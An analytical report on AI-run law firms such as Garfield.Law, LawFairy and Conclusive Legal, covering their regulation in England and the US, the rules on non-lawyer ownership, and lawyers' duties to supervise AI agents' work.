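Garfield's biggest test came in 2026 at Wandsworth County Court in London. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, said a client owed her £7,000. The client defended the claim and counterclaimed. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that Garfield prepared her case from the letter before action onwards, including the response to the counterclaim and four witness statements. She decided not to represent herself, so Young obtained the names of junior barristers, from whom she chose Dominic Li. After a three-hour hearing, the judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

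The Lawyer Portal (2026) reports that the claimant paid Garfield about £400 plus disbursements, and estimates that a traditional lawyer would charge around £2,500 for the claim documents alone in a disputed case. The winner of a small claim generally cannot recover legal costs from the loser, so that fee alone would have taken more than a third of her £7,000. Young's statement that the case would not have existed without Garfield is therefore believable.

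The win is weaker evidence about the quality of the AI's work. The judge had to decide whether there was an oral agreement and what its terms were, so much depended on the witnesses and on Li's questioning of them. Young says the judge must have seen Garfield's name on the papers and takes the lack of comment as a compliment, but judges have no particular reason to comment on adequate papers. The London law firm Slaughter and May noted in July 2026 that the judgment is unreported, so nobody outside the case can check what the judge thought of the statements.

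Accounts also differ on who did the work. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* reported that no lawyer handled the preparation. If Young's description in April still held, a lawyer had at least checked the documents the models wrote. Most likely, Garfield drafted everything and a lawyer approved it, which matters for judging whether the system can work alone.

By then clients had started more than 600 claims, worth between £30 and £10,000 each, and Garfield said it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. Clients started roughly ten claims a week, few enough for one experienced litigator to read. Garfield has therefore shown that AI can do most of the work on small debt claims cheaply under a lawyer's close supervision. It has not yet handled so many claims that checking everything would be impossible.

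There appear to be no public figures on complaints. In November 2026, Garfield's page in the app store of the accounting company Xero had only three reviews, all five-star. One reviewer, who called it a "wonderful app", has the same name as the founder, Philip Young.

### LawFairy and Conclusive Legal

LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, uses rule-based software much more extensively than Garfield. It covers more than 70 immigration and nationality routes. Immigration advice is not a reserved activity, but a separate law restricts who may give it. Raj Panasar, a former partner at two large firms, wrote the immigration rules into software as a series of decisions, so that the same facts always produce the same answer. A user pays £149 for a report on which visas they qualify for and why. Language models help with the interface but do not produce the legal conclusions.

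In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar said the system did not need ongoing supervision because it had been tested thousands of times, including by immigration lawyers. The SRA still requires someone to supervise the firm, so Panasar presumably means that no lawyer reads each report. He said the key to authorisation was that the SRA understood the rules were built in and it could audit the decisions. The same point persuaded the insurers. The SRA told Thomas that it had authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other firm.

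LawFairy completed its first consumer case in 2026. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes the case of "Tony", a Swiss national whose immigration adviser had made the serious mistake of preparing his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right one and put him in touch with Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, a solicitor at another firm, who found further unresolved issues, corrected the application and won approval in September. This is a single case that the company chose to publicise. LawFairy does not plan to offer that later advice itself, and it refers clients to a panel of 12 law firms and a few consultant solicitors.

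Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026 with SRA approval and private investors, handles larger civil and commercial disputes at fixed prices. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, compares the AI to a junior lawyer who writes the first draft. A solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm and advises the client on strategy. Conclusive charges £795 for a letter before action in its cheapest category, including a half-hour call. That is about a hundred times Garfield's price. The disputes are larger and more complex, but much of the difference pays for a solicitor's time.

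In Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026), Fitzgerald said there was "no room" for hallucinations because the AI draws only on trusted sources. That goes too far, because limiting the sources makes an invented case less likely, but a model can still misdescribe a real one. She also reported a test in which the system found all but one of 152 issues planted in a document. That is an impressive result for spotting known problems, but it doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms or misses problems that no one thought to plant.

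Of these firms, only Garfield is clearly AI-run, because its agents do most of the work on a claim. But rules limit the agents, and the client approves each step. LawFairy is automated, but its core is not AI in the usual sense, and Panasar prefers not to call it that. Conclusive is an ordinary law firm that uses AI heavily. Kyra Law is closer to Conclusive than to Garfield, since its solicitors also approve everything. Its co-founder told Rose that the AI's accuracy "varies a lot by the type of work".

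The trade website Artificial Lawyer was sceptical about Garfield in *Is Garfield the '1st AI-Driven Law Firm' A Big Deal?* (2025), arguing that many firms already use AI to produce work that a lawyer signs off, and that Garfield probably won approval because a lawyer takes responsibility for the output. This describes the legal position fairly but understates the practical change, since most firms that use AI do not let it run a case from the first letter up to the hearing.

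### Exceptions, discretion and complaints

Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that encoded rules may fail to recognise when a person's facts fall under an exception or call for discretion. Immigration law has many such cases. For example, an applicant may meet none of the fixed criteria but still have a strong claim because removal would break up a family. In Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy*, Nick Leale, a lawyer at the firm CM Murray, made the broader point that law is interpretative and someone has to apply rules to facts their drafters did not foresee.

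LawFairy replies that it automates only the rule-based parts of immigration law. Sebastian Jenks, its head of commercial, says that a large proportion of cases depend on objective criteria. The system flags other cases for human input, including those that raise questions of credibility, family life or asylum, and users can bring in an adviser with one click. Panasar adds that he can update the rules when the law changes, whereas a language model may still apply the old law from its training data.

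The reply answers part of the objection. Applying a salary threshold is arithmetic, and software will do it more consistently than a tired adviser. But the system can flag an unusual case only if it recognises the case as unusual, and Lund worries that it won't. A user who gets a clear "not eligible" may also give up without asking a solicitor. The best evidence would come from comparing LawFairy's reports with experienced solicitors' advice on difficult cases, including ones where the system raised no flag.

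Garfield is less exposed to this problem because its subject is narrower and a language model can take in facts that a form would leave out. Fixed rules are poorly suited to a disputed oral agreement like the one in Taquidir's case, where Garfield relied on its models, a lawyer's check and finally a barrister.

Lund also doubts that complaints systems are ready for cases in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. This objection is weaker for complaints about poor service. In England and Wales, an individual or very small business can take these to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order a firm to pay compensation without finding any one solicitor at fault. The firm and its insurer can also still face a negligence claim.

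The objection is stronger for professional discipline, which usually depends on what a particular solicitor did or failed to do. In Garfield's case, the SRA says named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and "for anything that goes wrong". The regulator therefore knows whom to question, but if Young had set up careful checks and an error still got through, it is unclear what misconduct the SRA could accuse him of.

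LawFairy Services, the authorised firm, delivers the legal service, while a separate company, LawFairy Ltd, develops the technology and licenses it out. A client harmed by a badly encoded rule can still complain about the firm, but the people who wrote the rule may work for LawFairy Ltd, which the SRA does not authorise or directly control.

### Similar help without authorisation

These safeguards apply only to firms that need authorisation or choose to seek it. In a response to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, the government gave four examples of companies using AI to widen access to justice. Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, reported on 4 December that three of them are unregulated: amicable, a divorce service that is setting up a regulated law firm; Valla, which helps with employment law; and Contend, whose AI assistant explains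 users' rights and helps them prepare legal documents. The fourth is LawFairy. The Ministry of Justice also confirmed another £3.6 million for LawtechUK, its legal technology programme, up to March 2029.

The government's choice is not improper, but it shows that clients can get similar help with very different protection. The bakery owner could ask either Garfield or an unregulated AI service to write a letter demanding payment from the café, because writing the letter is not a reserved activity. If Garfield got the letter wrong, she would be protected by the firm's regulation and compulsory insurance, and could complain to the Legal Ombudsman. She would have none of these protections with the unregulated service, and most customers would not know to ask about the difference.

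The rules also give companies a reason to avoid reserved work. A service that only drafts letters and explains rights can avoid the SRA's authorisation process, which took Garfield eight months, and the cost of insurance and compliance officers. Some businesses still value authorisation. Garfield advertises itself as the first AI law firm regulated by the SRA, and Fitzgerald pitches Conclusive to people who now use AI without the protection of regulation and insurance.

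The SRA has its own reason to keep authorisation achievable for AI-run firms. Young says regulators, judges and ministers were worried about people taking answers from general chatbots into court, and wanted regulated products as an alternative. Tougher conditions would protect the clients of authorised firms, but could also push developers and their customers towards services the SRA does not regulate.

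## Ownership: who may own and profit from an AI-run firm

One of Garfield.Law's two founders is not a lawyer. English law lets him own part of the firm, but nearly every American state would forbid it under Rule 5.4. This ban matters more to AI-run firms than to most others because AI-run firms need engineers, computing and a lot of money before they have clients, and few lawyers can supply all of that.

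### What the rule forbids

Quimbee's *Model Rule of Professional Conduct 5.4* lists four prohibitions. A lawyer may not share legal fees with a non-lawyer, or form a partnership with one if any of the partnership's work is legal practice. A lawyer may not let anyone who recommends the lawyer or pays for the client's representation direct the lawyer's judgement. A lawyer may not practise in a for-profit company if a non-lawyer owns any of it, serves as an officer, or has the right to control the lawyers' judgement. The exceptions are narrow. For example, Minnesota's *Rule 5.4 Professional Independence of a Lawyer* lets a firm pay a dead partner's estate and include its non-lawyer staff in a profit-based pay or retirement plan.

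Rules that bar outside investors from holding a financial interest in a law firm are usually justified by the risk of interference. An investor who wants volume could press a lawyer to spend twenty minutes on a bakery owner's buyout agreement that needs three hours. Such interference is hard to prove, so the rules ban the financial interest whether or not anyone interferes.

Critics answer that the rule began as protection from competitors. The American Bar Association adopted its ban on splitting fees with non-lawyers in 1928, when banks, trust companies and motoring clubs were selling legal help to their customers. In 1983 a commission proposed letting non-lawyers own firms under safeguards. A delegate asked whether Sears, the department store chain, could then open a law office. The answer was yes, and the delegates rejected the proposal. Adams and Matheson, two Minnesota law professors,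 call this attitude the "Fear of Sears". They argue for abolishing the rule and making investor-owned firms file public reports as listed companies do, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026).

A rule with a self-interested origin can still protect clients, and some current defenders of the ban on non-lawyer ownership are not lawyers fearing competition. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Selling Out* (2023), from an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the ban preserves loyalty and confidentiality and keeps out companies that fund lawsuits for profit. The American Tort Reform Association's *Comment in Opposition to Nonlawyer Law Firm Ownership and Fee-Sharing* (2026), supported by organisations of defence lawyers, urged the Tennessee Supreme Court to keep the ban. These groups also have an interest, because investors'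 money would help people sue their members. The court had acknowledged that its licensing requirements "necessarily limit the supply of legal services and increase their cost", and had asked whether the ownership rules should change. O'Brien's *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms* (2026) reports that the court decided against non-lawyer ownership in October 2026.

### Arizona's licences

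Arizona abolished its ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms on 1 January 2021. ABC15's *Arizona Supreme Court approves first licenses for nonlawyer owned firms* reported that the first two licences went to an estate-planning business and a firm that handled transactions. An applicant must satisfy a committee and then the state's supreme court, which makes the decision. The firm must also appoint a compliance lawyer, who is responsible to the regulator for the firm's compliance and can be disciplined personally.

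The Arizona Supreme Court can add conditions when it licenses a firm. Its *Administrative Order No. 2025-43* (2025), which licensed KPMG Law US, owned by the accounting firm KPMG, required the compliance lawyer to audit the law firm's policies and procedures twice a year and write a report each time. *Administrative Order No. 2026-99* (2026) set the same condition for Casium Legal, the law firm of a start-up that uses AI to prepare work visas.

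By April 2026 Arizona had approved more than 150 applications, according to The Washington Times (2026). Slightly fewer licensees are active because some have given up their licences, including three in 2024. There seems to be no official count of AI firms among them. The clearest example is Manifest Law, an immigration firm that runs on software from a separate company, Manifest OS. *AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion* (Rose, 2026) reports that Manifest OS raised $60 million this year and that its revenue has grown tenfold, although its founder would not give the figures.

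Findings on consumer harm vary with the sources researchers use. A 2025 study from Stanford Law School used official records and found "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm". Only two Arizona licensees had faced formal discipline, over procedure and oversight. Reporters at *The Arizona Republic* interviewed clients and read court files. LawNext's summary of their work, *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026), reports that clients or authorities had accused more than a dozen licensees of harming clients or breaking consumer protection law, and that at least half did business in other states. Some licensees worked more like call centres, passing cases to other lawyers. Several members of the committee that vets applicants also earned money advising applicants.

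Both accounts can be right, because formal discipline figures include only cases that a regulator has pursued, and Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, told the newspaper that the court lacks the capacity to "monitor people all the time". However, Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, points out that nobody has shown that these firms harm clients more often than lawyer-owned firms do. The complaints mostly concern advertising, robo-calls and referrals, so they provide little evidence about AI.

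Arizona has since tightened the programme. In March 2026 its judicial council required licensees to provide legal services themselves and to serve people in Arizona at least in part, as Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) reported. Later that year the committee recommended a licence for DMX Partners by a divided vote, but the Arizona Supreme Court found in *Administrative Order No. 2026-98* (2026) that the company had too little connection with the state.

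### Splitting a $1,000 fee

Elsewhere in the United States, most investors who want a share of legal work use a management services company. Lawyers own the law firm, outside investors own the service company, and a long-term contract joins the two. DLA Piper (2026) considers this arrangement more attractive than an Arizona licence for many firms and investors, although the licence gives investors a direct share of fees and a say in running the business. Large traditional firms are also interested. Holland & Knight's *McDermott's Private Equity Plan Could Test Long-Standing Bans on Outside Funding* (2026) describes McDermott Will & Schulte's plan to move its administration into a company that could take investors' money.

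Suppose the bakery owner pays $1,000 for her buyout agreement to a lawyer-owned firm that does 100 such jobs a month. The firm pays its service company a subscription of $60,000 a month, or $600 per job, for AI agents, support staff, marketing and billing. Another $300 of her fee pays the lawyers who check the work, and the last $100 is profit for the lawyers who own the firm. The service company spends $350 of its $600 on computing, engineers and staff, and its investors keep the other $250. The investors therefore receive $250 of the $350 combined profit without owning any of the law firm.

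If the service company charges 60% of the firm's revenue instead of a flat $60,000 a month, it still receives $600 of each $1,000 fee, but this is forbidden fee-sharing. If the firm does 150 jobs the next month, the subscription still costs $60,000, while the percentage costs $90,000. A percentage gives the investors a stake in every new client and every higher bill.

The Texas Professional Ethics Committee's *Opinion 706*, issued in 2025, considers almost this case. A company owned by non-lawyers offered law firms a platform of technology and support services for a fee based on their revenue. The company promised to pool and anonymise the revenue data, but the committee rejected the fee because it depended on the firm's earnings rather than on the amount or cost of the services. In 1990 the committee had rejected a lease that set a lawyer's rent as a share of receipts, because the landlord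 would have an incentive to send the lawyer clients. The committee does let lawyers own shares in a service company that does not practise law, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The lawyers who own the bakery owner's firm could therefore also receive part of the investors' $250.

*Everything Old Is New Again* (Rich, Porte and colleagues, 2025) traces similar reasoning through about three decades of opinions on companies that leased staff to law firms. It concludes that a service company may charge a flat fee, its costs plus a margin, a fee per employee or a subscription, if the price is close to market value. Rich and her colleagues work for Holland & Knight, which advises on these deals. The opinions are not quite unanimous, since South Carolina in 1991 accepted a percentage-based administrative fee for a staff-leasing company that did not interfere in legal work. Holland & Knight's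 *Ethics Guidance Lags Private Equity's Interest in Legal Field* (2026) reported in February that most states other than Texas had issued no formal guidance on the newer companies.

The market value of an AI platform is hard to establish when a company builds it for a single affiliated firm, because no other customer pays for it. A flat fee reduces the investors' interest in the firm's revenue but does not remove it, because the service company can ask for more at the next renewal, and a firm that has doubled its revenue can afford to pay.

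### Norm Law and Norm Ai

Norm Law has this two-company structure. Norm Ai builds laws and regulations into its agents and designs agents to monitor other agents. Norm Law's lawyers both use the agents and help improve them.

A joint announcement in August 2026, which LawFuel published, presents Norm Ai and Norm Law almost as one business. In it, Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, praises Norm Law's two new partners for the judgement and experience that clients expect "from their trusted counsel". Joint marketing breaks no rule if clients understand which company gives the legal advice. The terms on which Norm Law pays for the platform matter more, but they do not appear to be public. Texas would forbid Norm Ai from charging Norm Law a share of the fee for each deal, but a fixed subscription would probably be acceptable. A fixed sum per completed deal falls between the two, because the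 total would rise with Norm Law's business without being a percentage of its fees.

### Outside owners in England and Wales

Firms in England and Wales do not need this split. A firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority licenses as an alternative business structure can employ the solicitors, own the agents and pay dividends to investors who are not lawyers. If the bakery owner paid such a firm £1,000, investors could take their share of the profit directly, even as a percentage.

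Under the Legal Services Act 2007, the regulator has some power over a licensed firm's non-lawyer owners. They generally need approval to hold 10% or more of the firm, and the act forbids them from causing or substantially contributing to a breach of the firm's professional duties. An investor in an American service company usually has no equivalent duty to a legal regulator.

Lina AI, a company incorporated in the UK, owns the brand and technology that 35 lawyers in Europe pay a licence fee to use. *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that Lina AI plans to apply next year for an English alternative business structure (ABS) licence because its co-founder thinks turning a technology company into a law firm is "much easier" in England than in Belgium. Manifest intends to employ lawyers in London without an ABS licence, since immigration work can be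 regulated by the Immigration Advice Authority instead.

### Resistance in other states

Other states have responded to Arizona firms that work across state lines. California's *Business and Professions Code section 6156* forbids California lawyers to share fees with an out-of-state alternative business structure unless the lawyer is also licensed in that state, the fees are for services there, and that state's law governs. A lawyer who breaks the rule faces discipline and damages of $10,000 per violation or three times the consumer's loss, whichever is greater. The statute exempts contracts for a fixed dollar amount that does not depend on referrals or on the sum recovered. It applies to contracts made since 1 January 2026 and expires in 2030. Wilson Elser's *New California Law Prohibits Fee Sharing with Alternative Business Structures* notes that the statute does not define "indirect" sharing,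 so it is unclear how far the law reaches layered companies. According to The Washington Times, Florida, Maryland and Texas have also restricted lawyers' dealings with such firms, while Washington's supreme court has approved a pilot of non-lawyer ownership.

Colorado went further when Governor Jared Polis signed an act on 4 June that would bar alternative business structures from 12 August 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). *House Bill 26-1421* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) also forbids firms to pay service companies a percentage of fees, revenue or profits, though it permits flat and hourly payments. Clients can sue to recover the fees they paid. If the attorney general has not acted within 60 days of receiving notice, rival law firms can seek an injunction and make the offender hand over the money to the state. Contracts that breach the act are void, and the act lapses in September 2029.

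The act's definition of a legal fee could matter a great deal to AI-run firms. It includes revenue from legal services that reaches "technology platforms" or service providers, but excludes payments for "purely administrative, clerical, or operational support". A subscription for billing software is clearly permitted. A subscription for an agent that drafts the buyout agreement is harder to classify, because the agent does work that clients pay lawyers to do. A separate exception for fixed prices covers some legal services but not arrangements whose main purpose is to recover damages, so a firm that drafts contracts might qualify where an AI-run injury firm would not.

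The act fits poorly with the Colorado regulator's policy of tolerating some technology platforms that advise the public directly. A platform can seek protection under that policy without involving a lawyer, but if it brings one in to supervise, the act restricts their contract.

Utah is considering a middle course. A working group set out its options in an interim report to the Utah Supreme Court (February 2026). Non-lawyers could own up to 49% of a firm that provides only legal services, would owe fiduciary duties, and could not interfere with lawyers' judgement. Firms would register and report instead of passing an extensive vetting process, and would tell clients about their outside owners. The group opposed abolishing the rule. It also said that no alternative business structure had yet shown a measurable effect on access to justice, which weakens the main argument for reform.

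The working group warned that keeping the rule would favour large firms. A firm like McDermott can pay for advisers to set up a second company, but small practices and charities may not be able to. The final report was due later in 2026.

### Medicine and accounting

Lawyers borrowed the two-company arrangement from medicine. Many American states forbid ordinary corporations to practise medicine, so a doctor owns the practice and keeps control of diagnosis, treatment and the hiring of clinicians. An investor-owned company runs almost everything else. The doctor formally makes the decisions, but the company may control the premises, the staff and the contract that keeps the practice open. Oregon's legislators concluded that formal ownership was not enough to protect doctors' judgement, and in 2025 they forbade such companies to control matters like how long a doctor may spend with a patient.

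Private equity firms that invest in accounting usually split the business by type of work. State laws generally require licensed accountants to hold a majority of any firm that signs audits, so the licensed firm keeps the audits while an investor-owned company sells tax and consulting services. Law360's *What Law Firm MSOs Can Learn From Accounting Co. Model* (2026) presents these deals as a guide for law firms. But the accountants' investor-owned company can sell to clients directly, because much of an accounting firm's work is open to anyone. American states reserve most of a law firm's work for lawyers, so a legal service company has to earn its money from the law firm. The arrangement would transfer more easily to England, where giving legal advice and drafting ordinary contracts are not reserved activities.

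### Who controls the agents

Rule 5.4 rests on the assumption that lawyers exercise the judgement and a service company can supply everything else. Rich and colleagues say that the company may recommend workflow tools but may not decide which lawyer handles a case or whether it goes to trial. That division is clear for payroll and office space but much less clear for an AI agent that chooses which clauses to propose and which risks to raise with a lawyer.

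Suppose the service company notices that lawyers nearly always accept standard clauses releasing a departing partner from debts. It updates the agents to stop flagging them, which saves a few minutes on every job. The release in the bakery owner's agreement misses one loan, but her lawyer reads only what the agent flags and approves the agreement. The firm has probably complied with the ownership rule, because lawyers own all of it, it pays a flat subscription, and no investor has told anyone what to do. The service company has still influenced the legal work more than most shareholders could by pressing a lawyer in person, and the same update affects every client.

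Defenders of the arrangement reply that a lawyer can reject a draft, tell the agent to flag every release, or move to another supplier. Lawyers have long relied on research databases and standard forms that other companies write, and nobody thinks the publisher of a form controls the lawyer who edits it. In the Texas opinion, subscribing lawyers would direct and oversee the platform's use.

This argument is persuasive when a firm buys software on the open market and could change supplier within weeks. It is much less persuasive when the service company also provides the staff, the marketing and the firm's name. Norm Law could in principle leave Norm Ai's platform, but it would have to rebuild the way it works and probably find a new name. The power to reject a draft also doesn't help with a risk that the agent never raised.

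Lawyers would have more control if their contract with the service company let them approve changes to the agents, restore an earlier version, move their clients' data elsewhere and leave at an affordable cost. Rich and colleagues say lawyers must control staffing, strategy, settlement and client information, but their principles do not cover who approves updates to the agents. An ethics committee could require lawyers to approve updates without rewriting Rule 5.4.

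A stricter ban on investors would not solve the problem. A firm with no outside money that rents a general-purpose model still depends on a company that can change the model, though it can usually switch suppliers more easily. Lawyers who own the firm also gain from spending less time on checking. Licensing the firm and its owners together gives a regulator someone to question about the agents, but the agents' developer may still be outside the licensed firm. For example, Manifest Law holds the Arizona licence, while Manifest OS develops the software. Arizona's twice-yearly audits, where the court requires them, cover the firm's policies and procedures, so they would catch a bad update only if those policies required someone at the firm to record and test each change.

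## Supervision: what a professional must do to answer for an agent's work

In the bakery owner's case, the lawyer approved her agreement after reading only what the agent had flagged, and the release missed one loan. The ownership rules allow that. Whether the lawyer broke a professional duty depends on the supervision rules, which regulators wrote with junior lawyers and paralegals in mind.

### The duties in the American and English rules

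The American supervision rules, 5.1 and 5.3, judge supervisors mainly by whether they made reasonable efforts. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies both rules to AI. Managers must set clear policies on how the firm may use generative AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them. The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who uses software to summarise many long contracts need not read them all after testing the software by hand on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate. The opinion does not specify how large that set should be.

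Texas's ethics committee gave similar guidance in Opinion 705 in February 2025, telling lawyers to verify what AI produces. Both committees had in mind tools that draft, summarise or research when a lawyer asks. Their guidance is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own next step, writes to the other side or files a document, because the agent may have acted before the lawyer has anything to check.

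English rules, as written, go further. Under paragraph 3.5 of the SRA's code for solicitors, anyone who supervises other people's legal work must do so effectively and remains accountable for that work, however hard they tried to supervise it well. Paragraph 4.4 of the code for firms requires an effective system for supervising clients' matters, so the SRA can pursue the firm as well as the solicitor. Rule 9.4 of the authorisation rules requires every firm to have an experienced lawyer as a supervisor, but that lawyer may come from outside the firm, and the rule does not cap how much work one person may supervise.

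The SRA's guidance on these provisions, *Effective supervision*, brings the two systems closer together. The SRA accepts that negligent work does not always prove a failure of supervision, and it concentrates enforcement on serious breaches. But it may act on a serious failure to supervise even if no client has suffered. Paragraph 7.2 of the solicitors' code requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, so the SRA expects them to record why they designed their checks as they did. For example, a solicitor who reads only one in ten of an agent's drafts should record the reason for not reading the rest.

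### Mazur: who conducts litigation when someone else does the work

For six months, many English law firms did not know whether their ordinary way of delegating work was a crime. The uncertainty came from a claim for unpaid fees that the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys brought against Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Mr Middleton, who was not authorised to conduct litigation, did much of the work on the claim. A solicitor, Mr Ashall, supervised him through regular conversations about individual cases and a monthly meeting.

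Anyone who conducts litigation without authorisation commits an offence. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, appealed.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the appeal judges that a solicitor had to approve the documents before a clerk started any claim. The SRA proposed an exception for work such as simple debt claims. It accepted that a firm with rigorous controls could start some of these claims before an authorised individual knew about them. The Law Society then adopted the exception.

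*Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*, decided by the Court of Appeal on 31 March 2026, overturned the High Court's ruling. Sir Colin Birss held that, in the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation", "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim form, and "carry on" means directing and controlling those tasks and taking responsibility for them. So when a clerk issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf, the solicitor is the one carrying on the conduct of litigation. Solicitors had delegated in this way since Victorian times, and Birss found no sign that Parliament meant to stop them when it passed the Legal Services Act 2007.

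The solicitor must keep responsibility for the work and exercise proper direction, management, supervision and control. The court left the details to the regulators, but said that some work needs approval before it is done, while for routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample of the employee's output may be enough. Lady Justice Andrews added that the unauthorised person must "in truth" be acting on the solicitor's behalf.

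### The SRA's guidance of June 2026

Under the SRA's (2026) revised guidance, published on 12 June, firms must match supervision to risk, considering the harm that defective work could do, the judgement the work needs, the worker's experience and how much time the supervisor has. For low-risk, standardised work, checking a small sample may be reasonable, as long as it includes work that the employee did not ask the supervisor to look at.

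The SRA uses fictional firms to show when supervision is inadequate. Firm K has junior staff doing high-risk work in several areas of law, and it checks only a small sample because nobody could read every file. The SRA would not accept this, and tells firms that build their business on such work to pay for the supervision it needs. Firm H's supervision is also inadequate, because its supervisor looks at the work of ten paralegals only every few months.

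Firm A, which passes, handles small injury claims from road accidents. One solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals. The solicitor writes and controls every template and process, reviews figures on caseloads, settlements and complaints, and runs an audit programme. The solicitor also reserves one decision: whether a medical expert's report is adequate and helps the claim.

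The most useful example for an AI-run firm is the SRA's story about six human paralegals at a conveyancing firm. The firm gives them a detailed template for advising buyers on a developer's leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but the firm does not update the template, and the paralegals do not realise that they have to read the leases as well. The supervising partner does not sample their work and looks only at the tricky questions they bring to her. Clients receive wrong advice for more than five years, and the disciplinary tribunal fines the firm £15,000. An agent working from an outdated instruction would fail in the same way, and a lawyer who reads only what the agent flags would repeat the partner's mistake.

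The SRA's guidance has two short paragraphs on AI. The SRA says firms should consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice and make sure that people review the output with appropriate scrutiny and professional judgement. An authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The guidance gives no example of a firm that uses agents and does not indicate whether reviewing a sample of their work can ever be enough. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) argues that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator offers a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI-assisted work is effective.

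### Whether a ruling about clerks covers software

Mazur concerned delegation to people, and the judges did not consider AI. Philip Young, Garfield.Law's founder, had already argued after the High Court's ruling that the case could not affect his firm. He reasons in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation. OpenAI makes much the same argument about ChatGPT in Illinois. The argument is more convincing from Garfield, where a solicitor accepts responsibility for the documents.

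The Court of Appeal's reasoning supports Young's position better than his own argument does. If carrying on litigation means directing it and answering for it, a solicitor can do that whether a clerk, a case management system or an AI agent performs the tasks. The SRA already lets firms delegate through a written process built into a case management system, provided staff pass unusual cases to a supervisor. Garfield's design resembles this, because Young's rules fix which steps are possible and language models work within those rules.

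The same reasoning puts a solicitor at risk if their control is only nominal. The SRA says it may act where an unauthorised person in practice makes substantive decisions about a case or determines its strategy. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, asks what happens when an AI system selects the next step, writes the claim and triggers its filing while a lawyer gives it a token review. The Act does not define when such a system stops being a tool. Datoo compares the lawyer in this position to a fuse, which controls nothing and exists to fail when the system is under strain. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026) raises the same worry about lawyers who answer for judgements they did not reason through.

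A clerk who conducts litigation without real supervision commits an offence, but software cannot commit one. If an agent did the same work unsupervised inside an authorised firm, the SRA would probably treat it as a failure of supervision by the solicitor and the firm. An unregulated company faces greater legal risk. In *Ndole* (2018), a company without authorisation served a claim form for a client who had no solicitor. The Court of Appeal held that the company had taken responsibility for serving the document, unlike a postal worker who delivers one. People who represent themselves may conduct their own litigation but cannot delegate that right. A company whose agent files claims for them would have to show that the agent's role was mechanical, which becomes harder the more the agent decides.

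Much of the SRA's guidance does not transfer well to agents. Under the guidance, supervision must always include some direct discussion with the person doing the work, and that person should raise problems early and admit when a task is too difficult. An agent will answer questions about its draft, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the text. It may also fail to recognise when a task is too difficult for it.

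Olivia Dhein, who helps the law firm Baker McKenzie adopt AI, thinks lawyers hold software to an unfair standard. She points out on Young's podcast, Garfield AI's *Litigating AI*, that lawyers have always relied on other people's "black box brains" and checked the result. She is right that partners can't see a trainee's reasoning, but they have long experience of how trainees go wrong, and trainees leave clues. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron, who heads the scientific and technical committee of an Italian association of AI professionals, describes a partner who receives an AI-drafted research note about a time limit, citing six genuine authorities. A junior's note would usually show doubt through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph. The AI-drafted note reads as finished, so the partner checks the citations and signs it off without testing the conclusion.

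Judges also appear to expect more checking of AI than Mazur requires for people. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who sat on the Mazur appeal, said in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that the first rule for legal AI is that "none of its work product must be used without human checking". Hogan Lovells' *AI in courts demands disciplined legal workflows* reports a 2026 decision in which the Upper Tribunal expected the qualified professional in charge to ensure that documents are checked and only accurate ones reach the tribunal. The lecture is not binding, and the tribunal's wording does not rule out someone else doing the checking, but a firm that reads only a sample of its AI-drafted court documents before filing them would be taking a serious risk.

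### How many errors a review catches

Suppose a firm's agents complete N tasks and make a serious error in a share p of them. Lawyers review a share f of the tasks, chosen at random, and notice a share d of the errors in what they review. The firm catches an error only if a lawyer reviews that task and notices the problem, which happens with probability f × d. The number of errors that reach clients is therefore:

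N × p × (1 − f × d)

If agents make serious errors in 1% of 4,000 tasks, they make 40 serious errors. If lawyers review 10% of the tasks and notice 70% of the errors in them, they catch about three and miss 37. Reviewing every task for ten minutes would take them 667 hours, and they would still miss 12.

| Tasks reviewed | Hours of checking | Errors caught | Errors reaching clients |
|---|---|---|---|
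| None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10%, at random | 67 | 3 | 37 |
| 10%, chosen by risk, containing half the errors | 67 | 14 | 26 |
| All | 667 | 28 | 12 |

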